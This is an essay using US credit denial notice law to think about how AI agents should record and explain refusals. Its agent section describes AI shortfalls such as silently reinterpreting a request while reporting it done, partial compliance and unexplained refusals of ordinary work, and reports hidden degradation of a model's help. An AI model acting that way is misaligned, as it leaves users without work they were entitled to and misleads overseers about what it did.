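# What Credit Denial Reason Codes Teach About Explaining AI Agent Refusals and Decisions

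## How credit reason notices work

In the United States, a lender that turns down an application for credit must send the applicant a letter, called an adverse action notice, that gives its reasons or explains how to get them. Lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, and they usually pick them from a standard list of short, often numbered entries called reason codes, such as "length of residence" or "bankruptcy". Insurers that act on credit data must also notify the people affected. This long practice offers evidence on whether a standard list of reasons could make the decisions of AI systems auditable. A decision is auditable if someone other than the decision maker can test, from a record, whether the decision and the reason given for it hold up.

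Suppose a woman applies for a charge account at a department store. The store's scoring system gives her application 145 points, but approval requires 160, so the store sends her a letter giving three reasons for the denial. Now suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to collect last year's invoices from a shared mailbox and send them to an outside accountant. An AI agent is a system that does tasks by using tools (here, to open the mailbox, attach files and send mail), as well as answering. The agent gathers the invoices but does not send them. It replies that it cannot share personal information outside the company.

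The bookkeeper's request was refused, meaning that a rule, a judgment or a safety filter stopped the system from doing the task. If the mail server had been down, that would have been a failure, not a refusal. Some refusals are partial or silent, but this one came with a stated reason, which is the reason a person or system gives for a decision, whether or not it is the real one. The store's letter contains stated reasons too. The bookkeeper and the person who got the letter can't look inside the systems that turned them down, so they have to take a short explanation largely on trust.

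The two decisions were made very differently, though. The store asked every applicant the same questions, gave each answer a fixed number of points and compared the total with a fixed cut-off. Anyone who has the scoring table and her application can redo the sum and see where she lost points. The agent's task was open-ended. Nobody wrote down beforehand which facts would count for or against sending those invoices, and there is no total to recompute. The bookkeeper could get the same reply whether the company had banned outside recipients, the model had classified the invoices as containing private details, or a separate filter had blocked the outgoing message.

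### From points to reasons

The store's table is a scorecard, a scoring model that adds points for each applicant characteristic and compares the total with a cut-off. Large lenders were already using scorecards when Congress considered requiring lenders to give reasons. The Senate banking committee described them in a January 1976 report, kept in the White House file on the bill, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976). A typical system scored eight to twelve characteristics, and age was often among the best predictors.

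The lender sets the points by comparing the records of earlier applicants who turned out creditworthy with the records of those who did not. Answers that were more common among the creditworthy applicants earn more points. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets conditions for calling such a system statistically sound. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003) lists accepted statistical methods, reasonably recent data and periodic revalidation among them.

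Figures from one large retailer, printed by the Senate committee, indicate how well credit scoring worked in the spring of 1974. Among customers who had scored 180 to 189 points, the lowest band, 10.23 percent of the money owed was two to eight months overdue, compared with 2.02 percent among those who had scored 330 or more. The score sorted customers by risk, but even in the lowest band most of the money was not seriously late. A low score is therefore a forecast about people with similar answers and does not establish that a particular applicant will not pay. Some senators objected to judging applicants by the statistics of strangers, but the majority thought a careful scorecard was fairer than the impressions of individual loan officers.

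The department store's scorecard might have looked like this (the numbers are invented):

| Characteristic | Her answer | Points earned | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 8 months | 10 | 35 |
| Length of employment | 6 years | 40 | 45 |
| Bank references | Savings account only | 20 | 50 |
| Recent inquiries on credit report | 6 | 5 | 40 |
| Past payment record | No late payments | 70 | 70 |
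| **Total** | | **145** | **240** |

To turn points into reasons, the store compares the points she earned for each characteristic with a benchmark, the simplest being the most she could have earned. By that measure, she lost 35 points for recent inquiries (lenders' requests to see her credit report), 30 for bank references, 25 for residence and 5 for employment. Each characteristic has its own reason code, and the store puts the codes for the largest losses in the letter.

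The applicant missed the cut-off by 15 points. Full marks on inquiries, bank references or residence would each have got her the account, but full marks on employment would not. So there are several roughly equal reasons for the denial, not a single cause. Their order also depends on the benchmark. Her losses might rank differently if they were measured against an average applicant's points instead of full marks. The Federal Reserve set out methods for making the comparison in 1982.

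Reasons are harder to derive from the decisions of newer models, because a machine-learning model may not have a separate column of points for each characteristic. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note that lenders have adopted such opaque models for credit decisions and that researchers have proposed explanation methods for writing the notices. They read both the regulation and the purposes of the underlying law as requiring the listed reasons to accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision.

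### Where the duty came from

Congress built the duty in stages. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender or insurer that acted against someone because of a credit report had to tell that person and give the name and address of the credit bureau that supplied it. The lender did not have to explain what in the report had counted against the person. Leonor Sullivan, a member of the House banking committee, described the result in additional views from 1975, which are preserved in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file. She wrote that many rejected applicants went to the credit bureau, read their own record and found nothing that looked adverse.

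The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned credit discrimination by sex or marital status. Congress passed it as a Senate addition to a bill on bank deposit insurance, and it gave rejected applicants no express right to reasons. The Federal Reserve Board added that right when it wrote the regulation. Its first Regulation B took effect in October 1975 and already provided for a statement of reasons for denials and terminations, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976). Sullivan feared a successful legal challenge to the Board's authority to add the right, so she proposed an amendment to put it in the statute. The amendment failed in committee on an 18–18 tie.

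The Senate restored the right in a bill that would have accepted a "concise indication" of the applicant's credit deficiencies. Negotiators from the two chambers kept the provision but required a statement of reasons to contain the specific reasons for the action taken. The amendments, which President Ford signed in March 1976, also extended the ban on discrimination to cover race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights.

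The committee's main purpose was to deter discrimination. The senators reasoned that a lender who knows he may have to explain a decision is less likely to make it on improper grounds. The general counsel of the federal Office of Consumer Affairs made the same case to the White House, arguing that lenders who must explain their standards have an incentive to use only relevant ones. This argument had no figures to support it, and it assumes that a lender cannot easily write down a respectable reason for a decision made on other grounds.

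The senators also wanted to educate applicants. An applicant who learns that the problem was a short time at their current address, a recent job change or too much debt knows what to work on before applying again. The senators also predicted that giving reasons would help competition among lenders.

Some experience already supported the remaining purpose, correcting errors. Some lenders had given reasons before any law required it. Apparently, applicants often then corrected or added to their applications, and the lender made a profitable loan it would otherwise have refused. National BankAmericard, the card network that later became Visa, was already advising its member banks to give reasons. Reasons also addressed the problem Sullivan had complained of, since a person who knows which item counted can look for it in the credit file and dispute it.

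The committee debated whether lenders should have to send written reasons after every denial. Supporters argued that this would help enforcement by thoroughly documenting each lender's practices. Lenders testified that it would be expensive, and consumer representatives replied that the lenders were exaggerating. The committee decided that a blanket requirement was unnecessary, so lenders could either send reasons automatically or supply them on request. This choice also affected auditing, because a lender that writes reasons only on request may have no written reasons on file for applicants who never asked.

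### What a notice contains

Under the 1976 timetable, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision, unless the regulation allows longer for that class of credit. A lender that denies credit without giving its reasons must tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. Lenders that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give all these notices and reasons orally.

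The senators considered a short checklist sufficient if it reasonably indicated the grounds for denial, and did not want long personal letters. They printed examples already in use. One lender's letter listed a few possible reasons, such as length of employment, time in residence and "credit references too new", followed by a line for "other". In another letter, from April 1974, a lender turned the applicant down for length of residence, told him that the investigation had found nothing adverse, and invited him to apply again later.

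Today's sample forms descend from these. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve in 2011, provides ten of them in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. Form C-1 is the general one for a denial, termination or change of credit. After the applicant's details and a description of the action comes a checklist headed "Principal Reason(s)". A principal reason is a factor that mattered enough to the decision that the lender must disclose it. The checklist has 23 entries:

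- Several concern the application and its references, such as too few credit references or references the lender could not verify.
- Others cover employment, income and residence: irregular employment, too little income for the amount requested, debts too high in relation to income, temporary residence.
- The longest run deals with credit history, from "no credit file" and "limited credit experience" to late payments, court judgments, repossession and bankruptcy.
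- The last is collateral of insufficient value or the wrong type.

Below them is a 24th box, "Other, specify", with a blank line.

The second part of the form covers outside information. If the lender used a credit report, it names the credit bureau and tells the applicant that they have the right to get a free copy within 60 days and to dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, it gives the score, the date, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the score. The form ends with a notice that discrimination is banned and the name of the federal agency that enforces the ban against that lender.

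Notices usually give no more than four reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B sets no maximum but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Form C-3, the sample letter for scored applications, lists four: "insufficient bank references", "type of occupation", "insufficient credit experience" and the number of recent inquiries. The space for credit-score factors also has four blank lines, plus an optional entry for inquiries.

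Lenders may design their own notices, but proper use of form C-1 satisfies the duty to state reasons, so they have a strong motive to stay close to it. If the form does not list the factor a lender actually used, the lender may not tick the nearest entry. It should add the missing factor to the list or write it in under "other". In the CFPB's example, a lender that considers only references from banks, and ignores those from finance companies, must give "insufficient bank references" as its reason, because "insufficient credit references" would misstate what the lender checked. A lender whose common reasons are absent from the form should change the form.

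The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt the application, so a notice can simply say "length of residence." The department store's applicant learns that her address history counted against her, but the store does not have to tell her that eight months was too short, how long would have been enough, or how many points she lost. This may be enough to deter lenders from using improper factors, because they would still have to name them. But the applicant learns little from such a reason, and "type of occupation" is even less useful to someone who does not intend to change occupation. After lenders adopted AI models, there were disputes over how specific a reason has to be, and the CFPB issued circulars on the question.

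### The law after the 2026 rule

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective July 21 (law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The main change removed the "effects test", also called disparate impact. Under that test, a lending practice that was neutral on its face could still be unlawful discrimination if it fell much harder on a protected group and the lender could not justify it. The Federal Reserve wrote the test into the regulation in 1977, relying on a 1976 Senate report that endorsed the idea. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) concludes that the statute has no wording about effects and does not authorize disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the statute allows them.

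The CFPB's amendments left the duty to give reasons in place. They covered only disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose credit programs, which serve groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. The CFPB's amended *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* still lists requiring creditors to notify applicants of action taken among its purposes. It also keeps the definition of adverse action, and its exception for small informal credit still refers to a separate section on notifications. The bureau's overview page for the regulation lists adverse action notices among the topics covered. The right to reasons has also been in the statute since 1976, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. Congress left the Federal Reserve Board the rules for certain car dealers, so the Board kept its own version of the regulation, which also requires notice.

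The change limits what a rejected applicant can do with a reason. Suppose a notice cites length of residence, and that factor excludes far more applicants of one race than of another. Under the old regulation, the applicant could have used that reason to start a discrimination claim without proof of intent. Under the bureau's current reading, the applicant could not, so the notice now helps enforce a narrower ban on discrimination than the senators had in mind when they called reasons a deterrent.

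In a separate rule of May 1, 2026, the CFPB dropped denial reasons from the data that lenders must report about small-business credit. A business owner can still ask a lender why it denied credit, but the bureau will not collect the reasons, so outsiders will not find them in its data.

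## Which decisions require a reason

A lender owes reasons only for an adverse action, and Regulation B defines the term more narrowly than a disappointed customer might expect. In the Federal Reserve Board's version of the regulation, which defines the term in the same words as the CFPB's version, a lender takes adverse action when it does any of the following:

- It refuses to grant credit in "substantially the amount or on substantially the terms" requested. This does not count if the lender makes a counteroffer (a different amount or other terms) and the applicant uses or expressly accepts it.
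- It closes an account or makes its terms worse, unless it does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class.
- It refuses to raise the credit limit of someone who applied for an increase.

There are also five exclusions, which take precedence if an action fits both lists. A lender does not have to give reasons if the customer expressly agreed to the change in terms, if the lender acted because the account was inactive, delinquent or in default, if the law forbids the credit, or if the lender does not offer that type of credit. The remaining exclusion covers most refusals to authorize a purchase at the point of sale, such as a card declined in a shop.

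A bank therefore has to explain an interest rate increase for one cardholder, but not an increase on every card of one kind. Lenders have limited freedom to decide what counts as a class. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the official commentary on the regulation, a lender takes adverse action if it closes its accounts with low limits and keeps those with higher limits.

### Borderline cases

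If an applicant asks a bank for a $10,000 loan, the bank may offer her $6,000 instead. If she accepts, there was no adverse action, and the bank doesn't have to explain why it wouldn't lend the other $4,000. If she doesn't accept, the bank has denied her application and owes her reasons. According to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in the Federal Reserve's newsletter Consumer Compliance Outlook, the bank must send the counteroffer within the usual 30 days, and an adverse action notice if she has not accepted within 90 days. It can also combine the two in one letter at the start, so that she can learn why the bank wouldn't lend the full amount before she decides whether to take less.

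Regulation B also gives an applicant no right to reasons when she accepts worse terms than she requested, such as 12 percent interest instead of 8. If she never named a rate, the bank arguably did not refuse any term she requested. Separate federal rules on risk-based pricing cover some of these cases, but Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes how lenders can comply by sending every applicant a notice with their credit score. She cannot learn from that notice that she got a worse deal than other people.

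When an application is incomplete, the bank's options depend on whether it has enough information to decide. If it doesn't, and the applicant could have supplied what is missing, the bank may deny the loan and give "incomplete application" as the reason. Or it may write to her, listing what is missing, setting a deadline and warning that it will otherwise drop the application. If she does not reply, it owes her nothing more. But if the bank had enough information and turned her down, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* does not allow it to cite incompleteness. It must give the real reasons; otherwise it could blame almost any denial on a missing form.

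A lender's refusal to raise a cardholder's credit limit is adverse action if she applied for the increase through the lender's usual procedures. If she tries to spend more than her limit and the shop's terminal declines the card, that is not adverse action. Declining a purchase because the pattern of spending suggests fraud is not adverse action either, so she has no right to learn why the lender declined it.

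A consumer can be protected as an applicant without using the word "application." If she only asks about a loan, and the lender evaluates her information and tells her that it would not approve one, the lender has turned her inquiry into an application and denied it. According to the CFPB, whether an inquiry becomes an application depends on how the lender responds, not on what the consumer says or asks.

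### When the harm is a higher price

In insurance, the usual harm is a higher premium. The Fair Credit Reporting Act counts "an increase in any charge" for insurance as adverse action, and requires notice if the insurer based the increase wholly or partly on a credit report. But a new customer has no earlier premium to compare with, so it was unclear what counted as an increase for them. This was a central issue in the Supreme Court case *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007).

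In one of them, Ajene Edo had applied to GEICO for car insurance. GEICO sold policies through four subsidiaries at different prices, and its computer system used each applicant's credit score and other information to choose the subsidiary and the rate. Edo got a standard policy at a rate above the lowest. GEICO had once sent notices to everyone who did not qualify for its cheaper "preferred" policies. Later it began checking what each applicant would have been offered with a "neutral" score, which left out credit history, and sent a notice only if the neutral score would have led to a lower price. Edo's result was the same with a neutral score, so GEICO sent him no notice. In the other lawsuit, Safeco had charged Charles Burr and Shannon Massey more than its best rates. It sent no notices because it believed that the first price it offered a customer could not be an "increase".

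The Court disagreed with Safeco on that point. It accepted the government's analogy of a gas station owner who charges people he dislikes more than the posted price. Even a first-time customer he dislikes pays an increased price. But the Court also held that an insurer bases an increase on a credit report only if the customer would have paid less without the report. It therefore measured the increase from the premium for a neutral score, rather than from the premium for the best possible score, as the government and the customers had wanted.

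The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose four drivers have the same car and the same driving record, and differ only in their credit (the premiums are invented):

| Premium with actual score | With neutral score | With best score | Notice under the Court's rule? | Notice if measured from the best score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,300 | $1,100 | $800 | Yes | Yes |
| $1,100 | $1,100 | $800 | No | Yes |
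| $1,000 | $1,100 | $800 | No | Yes |
| $800 | $1,100 | $800 | No | No |

Edo was in the same position as the second driver. The third driver's case illustrates a drawback of the rule. Suppose her credit report wrongly includes a stranger's unpaid debt, and that she would have the best score without it. The mistake costs her $200 a year, but she gets no notice because her credit still gets her a premium below the neutral one.

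The Court admitted that this was a loophole and said it did not know how often such cases would occur. It was more worried that consumers would get too many notices. Only a minority of customers get the best rates, so under the government's rule most new customers would receive a notice, and the Court expected them to treat it like junk mail. It had no figures for this either, and Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, called the prediction speculation. He would have deferred to the government's view, which drew on the Federal Trade Commission's expertise, that consumers generally benefit from these notices however common they are.

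Stevens also pointed out that insurers choose their own neutral score. They would probably base it on a typical applicant with no credit report, who is unlikely to be a good risk. If the insurer in the example raised its neutral premium from $1,100 to $1,400, the first driver would no longer get a notice either, although she would still pay $1,300. An insurer that rejected everyone without a credit report would never owe a notice to a new customer it accepted, because it would have rejected that customer without the report. The majority's argument about causes is sensible, but it lets insurers influence when they owe a notice.

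For renewals, the Court chose a different baseline, the customer's previous premium. If the third driver's credit worsens and her premium rises from $1,000 to $1,050, she should get a notice, even though she still pays less than the neutral premium. If the first driver's premium stays at $1,300, the insurer does not have to send her another notice each year.

### What state insurance laws add

State laws go beyond the federal notice by requiring reasons. Many of their terms appear in the *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025), which comes from the National Council of Insurance Legislators. A model act is a draft that states can adopt or change. This one dates from 2002 and applies to personal policies such as car and home insurance.

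Under the model act, an insurer that takes adverse action based on credit information must describe up to four factors that were the "primary influences". The description must be clear and specific enough for a person to identify the basis for the decision, so phrases such as "poor credit history" or "poor insurance score" are not enough. New York's law, published by the New York State Senate as *Adverse action notification*, has the same limit and the same ban on generic phrases. *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a state-by-state chart from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, lists a limit of four factors as well as a duty to file scoring models with the state insurance department.

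The model act weakens its ban on generic phrases by treating standardized explanations from credit bureaus and other outside vendors as compliant. An insurer can apparently copy a vague reason from a vendor's list, even though writing its own vague reason would break the rule. Standardized explanations save insurers drafting work and may give customers of different companies comparable wording, but nobody has to check that a particular customer could understand the decision from them.

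The model act also has the weakness that Stevens complained of. It lets an insurer treat people without credit information as neutral, "as defined by the insurer". Its definition of adverse action closely follows the federal one and sets no baseline for a first premium. In a state that adopts the Supreme Court's reading, the third driver would therefore get neither a notice nor reasons. If a dispute shows that a current customer's credit information was wrong, the act requires the insurer to recalculate the premium within 30 days of learning this and refund up to 12 months of overpayments. But a customer who doesn't know that her credit affected the price has little reason to look for a mistake, so she may never get the refund.

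She would know that the insurer might look at her credit, because the model act requires insurers to say so when someone applies. Every new applicant gets this general warning, whatever their premium turns out to be.

### What an AI agent can do short of full compliance

Credit law assumes that the customer usually knows what she asked for and what she got. With an AI agent, this is less certain. Take the bookkeeper who asked for last year's invoices to go to an outside accountant. The agent, or the software around it, could fall short of that request in at least six ways:

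| What happens | Example | Would the bookkeeper know that there had been a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | The agent replies that it will not send the invoices. | Yes |
| Partial compliance | The agent leaves out the invoices that show home addresses. | Only if the agent mentions it or someone counts the files |
| Silent reinterpretation | The agent sends a table of monthly totals and reports that it has finished. | Probably not until the accountant complains |
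| Separate filter | Another program blocks the outgoing email. | Perhaps not, since it may look like a technical fault |
| Missing permission | The agent can read the mailbox but cannot send from it. | The failure is clear, but not whether someone chose the limit |
| Weaker model | A less capable model takes over the task. | Only if the software shows the change |

A missing permission counts as a refusal if an administrator withheld it as a matter of policy, but as a failure if nobody had set it up yet. The bookkeeper might see the same message in both cases.

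In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 language models. The models complied fully with 17 percent of the prompts and partly with 4 percent. A safety filter blocked 2 percent, and for the remaining 77 percent the model replied without doing what the user had asked. Of those replies, 23 percent gave no reason, and 10 percent left the user to infer the refusal. These were chat replies to harmful requests, so the rates would probably be very different for agents doing office work.

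Li and colleagues' method of counting is more useful here than the rates they found. Models sometimes announced a refusal and then answered anyway, or said they would answer and then didn't, so the researchers classified each response by what it delivered. The rule on credit inquiries likewise depends on what the lender did. Counting only announced refusals would miss silent reinterpretations and much partial compliance, the cases where the user most needs to hear about the decision.

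When a product uses filters, its developer may know about a refusal that users never see. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes three ways a request can be refused. A classifier (a program that screens text for prohibited content) can stop an answer while the model is writing it, a check on the input can return an error, or the model can decline in ordinary prose. When a classifier stops an answer, the developer's software receives a technically successful response with a field that marks the refusal, so a developer who monitors only errors will miss it. Anthropic also recommends having another Claude model retry refused requests instead of showing users a refusal. The user may well get a good answer this way, but may never learn that the first model was stopped.

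### When a weaker model answers

In June 2026, Anthropic went further and hid one kind of restriction from developers as well. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the system card, a long safety document that Anthropic had just released with Claude Fable 5. The quoted passage covers requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. Anthropic would make Fable less effective on these requests by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal computations or making small changes to its trained parameters. It would not switch to another model or tell the user. When a request triggered the safeguards on cybersecurity or biology, however, the intervention was visible.

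Anthropic said the practice affected 0.03 percent of developers. Ready, who trains small AI models for his own travel app, objected that he could no longer tell whether a bad answer meant that Fable had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden policy had applied. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from researchers, developers and policy experts within hours of the release. Anthropic had disclosed the practice, but in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Like the insurer's general warning about credit checks, the disclosure described what might happen, and developers could not learn from it whether they had been affected.

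The company soon reversed course. On June 11, WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologized for making "the wrong trade-off" and would now visibly pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. According to help text quoted by Constellation Research, users of Anthropic's own apps see a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, so one flagged question can affect the harmless ones that follow. When Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users who see the notice can tell that their request was flagged, and can rephrase it or complain.

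In credit terms, the visible switch is a counteroffer, because the user asked for one model, got another and can decide whether to accept its answer. Under Regulation B, a user who accepted would have no right to reasons, which seems tolerable as long as the switch is obvious. Secretly weakening an answer is worse, because the user can't decide whether to accept a change they don't know about.

The reasoning in *Safeco* transfers less well. Under the Court's approach, the user would need a notice only if the safeguard made the answer worse than it would have been without it. Often it might not, since Anthropic expects Opus to answer most legitimate blocked requests well. But the user can't get the unrestricted answer for comparison, so only Anthropic could run that test, just as only the insurer knows its neutral score. Checking whether a switch took place is much easier. Stevens made a similar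 argument about credit reports when he wrote that what a company did matters more than what it might have done.

Some of the exclusions in Regulation B would also cause trouble if someone copied them into rules for agents. The regulation doesn't require a bank to give reasons when it declines a card on suspicion of fraud, or when it doesn't offer the type of loan requested. A filter that blocks an agent's email is much like the first case, and a missing permission is much like the second. The agent's user would therefore get no reasons in two situations where it is already hard to tell a decision from a fault.

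### Whether approvals need reasons

Lenders do not have to explain approvals, or even announce them in words, since the CFPB accepts handing over the card or the money as notice. This fits the purposes Congress had in 1976, because an approved applicant has no denial to contest and no shortcoming to fix. The lender also has its own motive to be careful, since it could lose money on a mistaken approval.

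The best argument for requiring reasons for approvals is that the person who delegates a purchase or payment to an AI agent bears the loss if it goes wrong, and may have no other sign of a problem. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent pays a $4,800 invoice from a regular supplier whose bank details changed the week before, and the invoice turns out to be fake. The bookkeeper's company has lost $4,800 even though the agent refused nothing. A short reason, such as "known supplier, amount matches purchase order", would have shown that the agent had not considered the new bank details.

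Records of approvals also help outsiders test refusals. If an agent refuses to pay one supplier because there is no purchase order, an auditor will want to know whether it paid others without one. Lenders must generally keep records of consumer applications, including approved ones, for 25 months, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook. A lender's files can therefore show how it treated similar applicants, even though it never wrote down why it approved any of them.

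The main argument against requiring a reason for every decision is volume. An agent that orders office supplies may make hundreds of small decisions a month, and the Court's worry about junk mail applies more strongly to hundreds of messages than to one letter from an insurer. Reasons for approvals are also harder to write. A lender can explain a denial by listing where the applicant fell short, but an approved applicant may not have fallen short anywhere. An agent could truthfully give "all checks passed" as the reason for every payment it made, and that would include the fake invoice if nobody had given it a check for changed bank details.

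These objections apply more to sending reasons than to recording them. The agent could log a brief entry for every payment, listing the checks it ran, and nobody would need to read it until something went wrong. The bookkeeper would need a message only when something changed, such as a new supplier, new bank details or an unusual amount. The Court reached a similar compromise for renewals, where the insurer notifies the customer when the price goes up, but not every time she pays the higher price.

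## How the principal reasons are chosen

A denied applicant has often lost points on many characteristics, but a notice usually gives no more than four reasons. The lender therefore has to decide which lost points mattered most, and the answer depends on whom it compares the applicant with.

The Federal Reserve Board addressed this choice in a 1982 interpretation, and the main rules remain in the official commentary on Regulation B. The reasons must come from factors that the lender's system actually scored, so a lender that doesn't score occupation can't cite it. The lender also can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

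Some lenders also reject certain applicants regardless of their score, such as anyone who has declared bankruptcy. When such a rule causes a denial, the lender must name the specific factor. It doesn't have to compare the applicant with anyone, because the rule alone was enough for the denial.

Many lenders combine a scorecard with a review by a loan officer, and the reasons for a denial must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If her score was high enough but the officer turned her down, the lender must give reasons from the officer's review, even if the scorecard counted the same facts. If her score fell between the ranges for approval and denial and the officer then turned her down, the reasons must come from both stages.

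These rules suit AI agents well. If the bookkeeper's agent declined to send the invoices because the company bans outside recipients, the ban would be like an automatic denial, and the agent should simply name it. If the model had tried to send them and a separate filter had blocked the message, the reason should come from the filter. An explanation the model made up afterwards would describe a stage the request had already passed. To follow these rules, the software would have to record which stage stopped the task.

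### Two approved comparisons

When the lender decides by total score, the commentary approves two ways of picking reasons. In both, the lender looks for the characteristics on which the applicant fell furthest below the average points of a reference group. That group can be either the people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark or all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method, but the commentary does not define that term.

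The two approved methods can produce different principal reasons. In an invented example, an applicant scores 185 on a scorecard with a cut-off of 200. Card utilization is the share of her credit limits she is using.

| Characteristic | Her points | Average of those who barely passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 85 | 25 |
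| Card utilization | 35 | 52 | 17 | 55 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 38 | 8 | 60 | 30 |
| Recent inquiries | 60 | 42 | None | 45 | None |
| **Total** | **185** | **202** | **17** | **245** | **60** |

When she is compared with people who barely passed, her biggest problem is utilization, followed by payment history and then length of credit history. The order reverses when she is compared with all applicants, even though her application, the scorecard and the decision are the same.

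The order changes because the two groups differ mainly in length of credit history. The average applicant earns 60 points for it, while people who barely passed earn 38. Her short history is therefore unusual among applicants in general but fairly normal among those who barely passed. The two groups are almost the same on utilization.

If the notice lists three reasons, the applicant gets the same three from either lender but in a different order, and she may well take the first as the most important. If it lists two, she learns about utilization and payment history from one lender, and about length of credit history and payment history from the other. The lists can differ more when a scorecard has 20 characteristics and the notice has room for four reasons.

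The department store in the earlier example measured losses from the maximum score for each characteristic, which can produce yet another order. If the maximums here were 120 for payment history, 80 for utilization, 70 for length of history and 60 for inquiries, payment history would come first, with a loss of 60 points. This method tends to favor characteristics worth more points. It isn't one of the two approved methods, so a lender that used it would need results similar enough to those from one of them.

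Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval standard. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, and Congress wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short. This is a good argument, but under this comparison a weakness drops down the list if most people who barely passed share it. The applicant above earned half the average applicant's points for length of history, yet that factor comes last when the lender compares her with people who barely passed.

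It is hard to tell which methods lenders use. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, doubt that firms use the two methods in the commentary. Lenders' methods vary even for simple models, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide from the nonprofit research center FinRegLab. The sample notices have no entry for the reference group, so applicants usually won't know what comparison produced their reasons.

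### Principal reasons and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Barocas and his co-authors contrast the notice "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" with the counterfactual that $5,000 more in income would have got the applicant the loan. Computer scientists usually find counterfactuals by searching for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would cross the decision boundary, the line between approval and denial.

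Barocas and colleagues point out that neither approved method measures the distance to this boundary. The applicant in the table needed 15 more points, but neither ranking used that number. If her utilization alone had matched that of the people who barely passed, she would have scored 202 and got the credit. Matching them only on payment history would have left her at 195, and only on length of history at 193. Utilization was both the leading reason and the most useful one in this comparison, but the method doesn't guarantee this. When the lender compares her with all applicants, the leading reason is length of credit history, which she can do little about except wait.

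Barocas and colleagues slightly overstate the difference, though. They describe one of the approved reference groups as the people who receive credit, but the commentary limits it to those at or slightly above the passing score, right next to the boundary. The method therefore uses the boundary to choose whom to compare the applicant with, but not to measure how far she fell short.

The two kinds of explanation also have different purposes. Barocas and colleagues see principal reasons as a justification for the applicant, who deserves to know which factors dominated the decision, including those she can't change. Counterfactuals are practical guidance, so they favor factors on which she narrowly fell short and could improve before applying again. An applicant might learn from a counterfactual how to qualify next time without learning what counted most against her.

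That omission could hide discrimination. If a decision depended largely on race, a search for easy changes would skip race and might suggest paying off a credit card. The applicant would wrongly conclude that the result had been under her control. Since Congress required reasons mainly to deter discrimination, counterfactuals would be a poor replacement for principal reasons, even if they are a useful addition.

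Counterfactuals also need a common scale, because finding the "smallest change" requires deciding how many dollars of income equal a year in a job. Lenders typically derive the scale from their own data. If one lender treats $5,000 of income as equal to a year of employment and another uses $10,000, they could give the same applicant different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for her to earn more or stay in her job longer.

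Barocas and colleagues make the same criticism of principal reasons. It is weaker for a scorecard, because the approved methods compare points rather than dollars and years, and points put every characteristic on one scale. That scale measures how much each characteristic counted in the lender's decision, which is what a justification should report, but not how hard it would be for the applicant to change.

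Both approaches leave the lender a good deal of discretion. To write a counterfactual, for instance, the lender has to choose the interest rate of the hypothetical loan. Barocas and colleagues warn that it could choose the rate that earns it the most money.

### Dividing a gap with Shapley values

Machine-learning models often combine characteristics, so they may have no separate points to compare. High utilization might matter much more for someone who has just missed two payments than for someone who always pays on time. FinRegLab notes that such interactions make it hard to isolate what a single characteristic contributed.

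Some lenders first tried to get around this by training a simpler proxy model to imitate the complex one, then explaining the proxy in the usual way. FinRegLab reports wide agreement that these explanations are not accurate enough, and advises against using them for notices.

The Shapley value is a more common tool in research on credit notices. It divides a difference in a model's output among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could change. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to share the gains from a cooperative game among the players. For a credit notice, the inputs replace the players, and the method divides the gap between the denied applicant's result and that of an approved reference profile.

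Suppose a model has two inputs and produces a risk number, where higher is worse (the figures are again invented):

| | Low utilization | High utilization |
|---|---|---|
| **No late payments** | 10 | 20 |
| **Late payments** | 30 | 60 |

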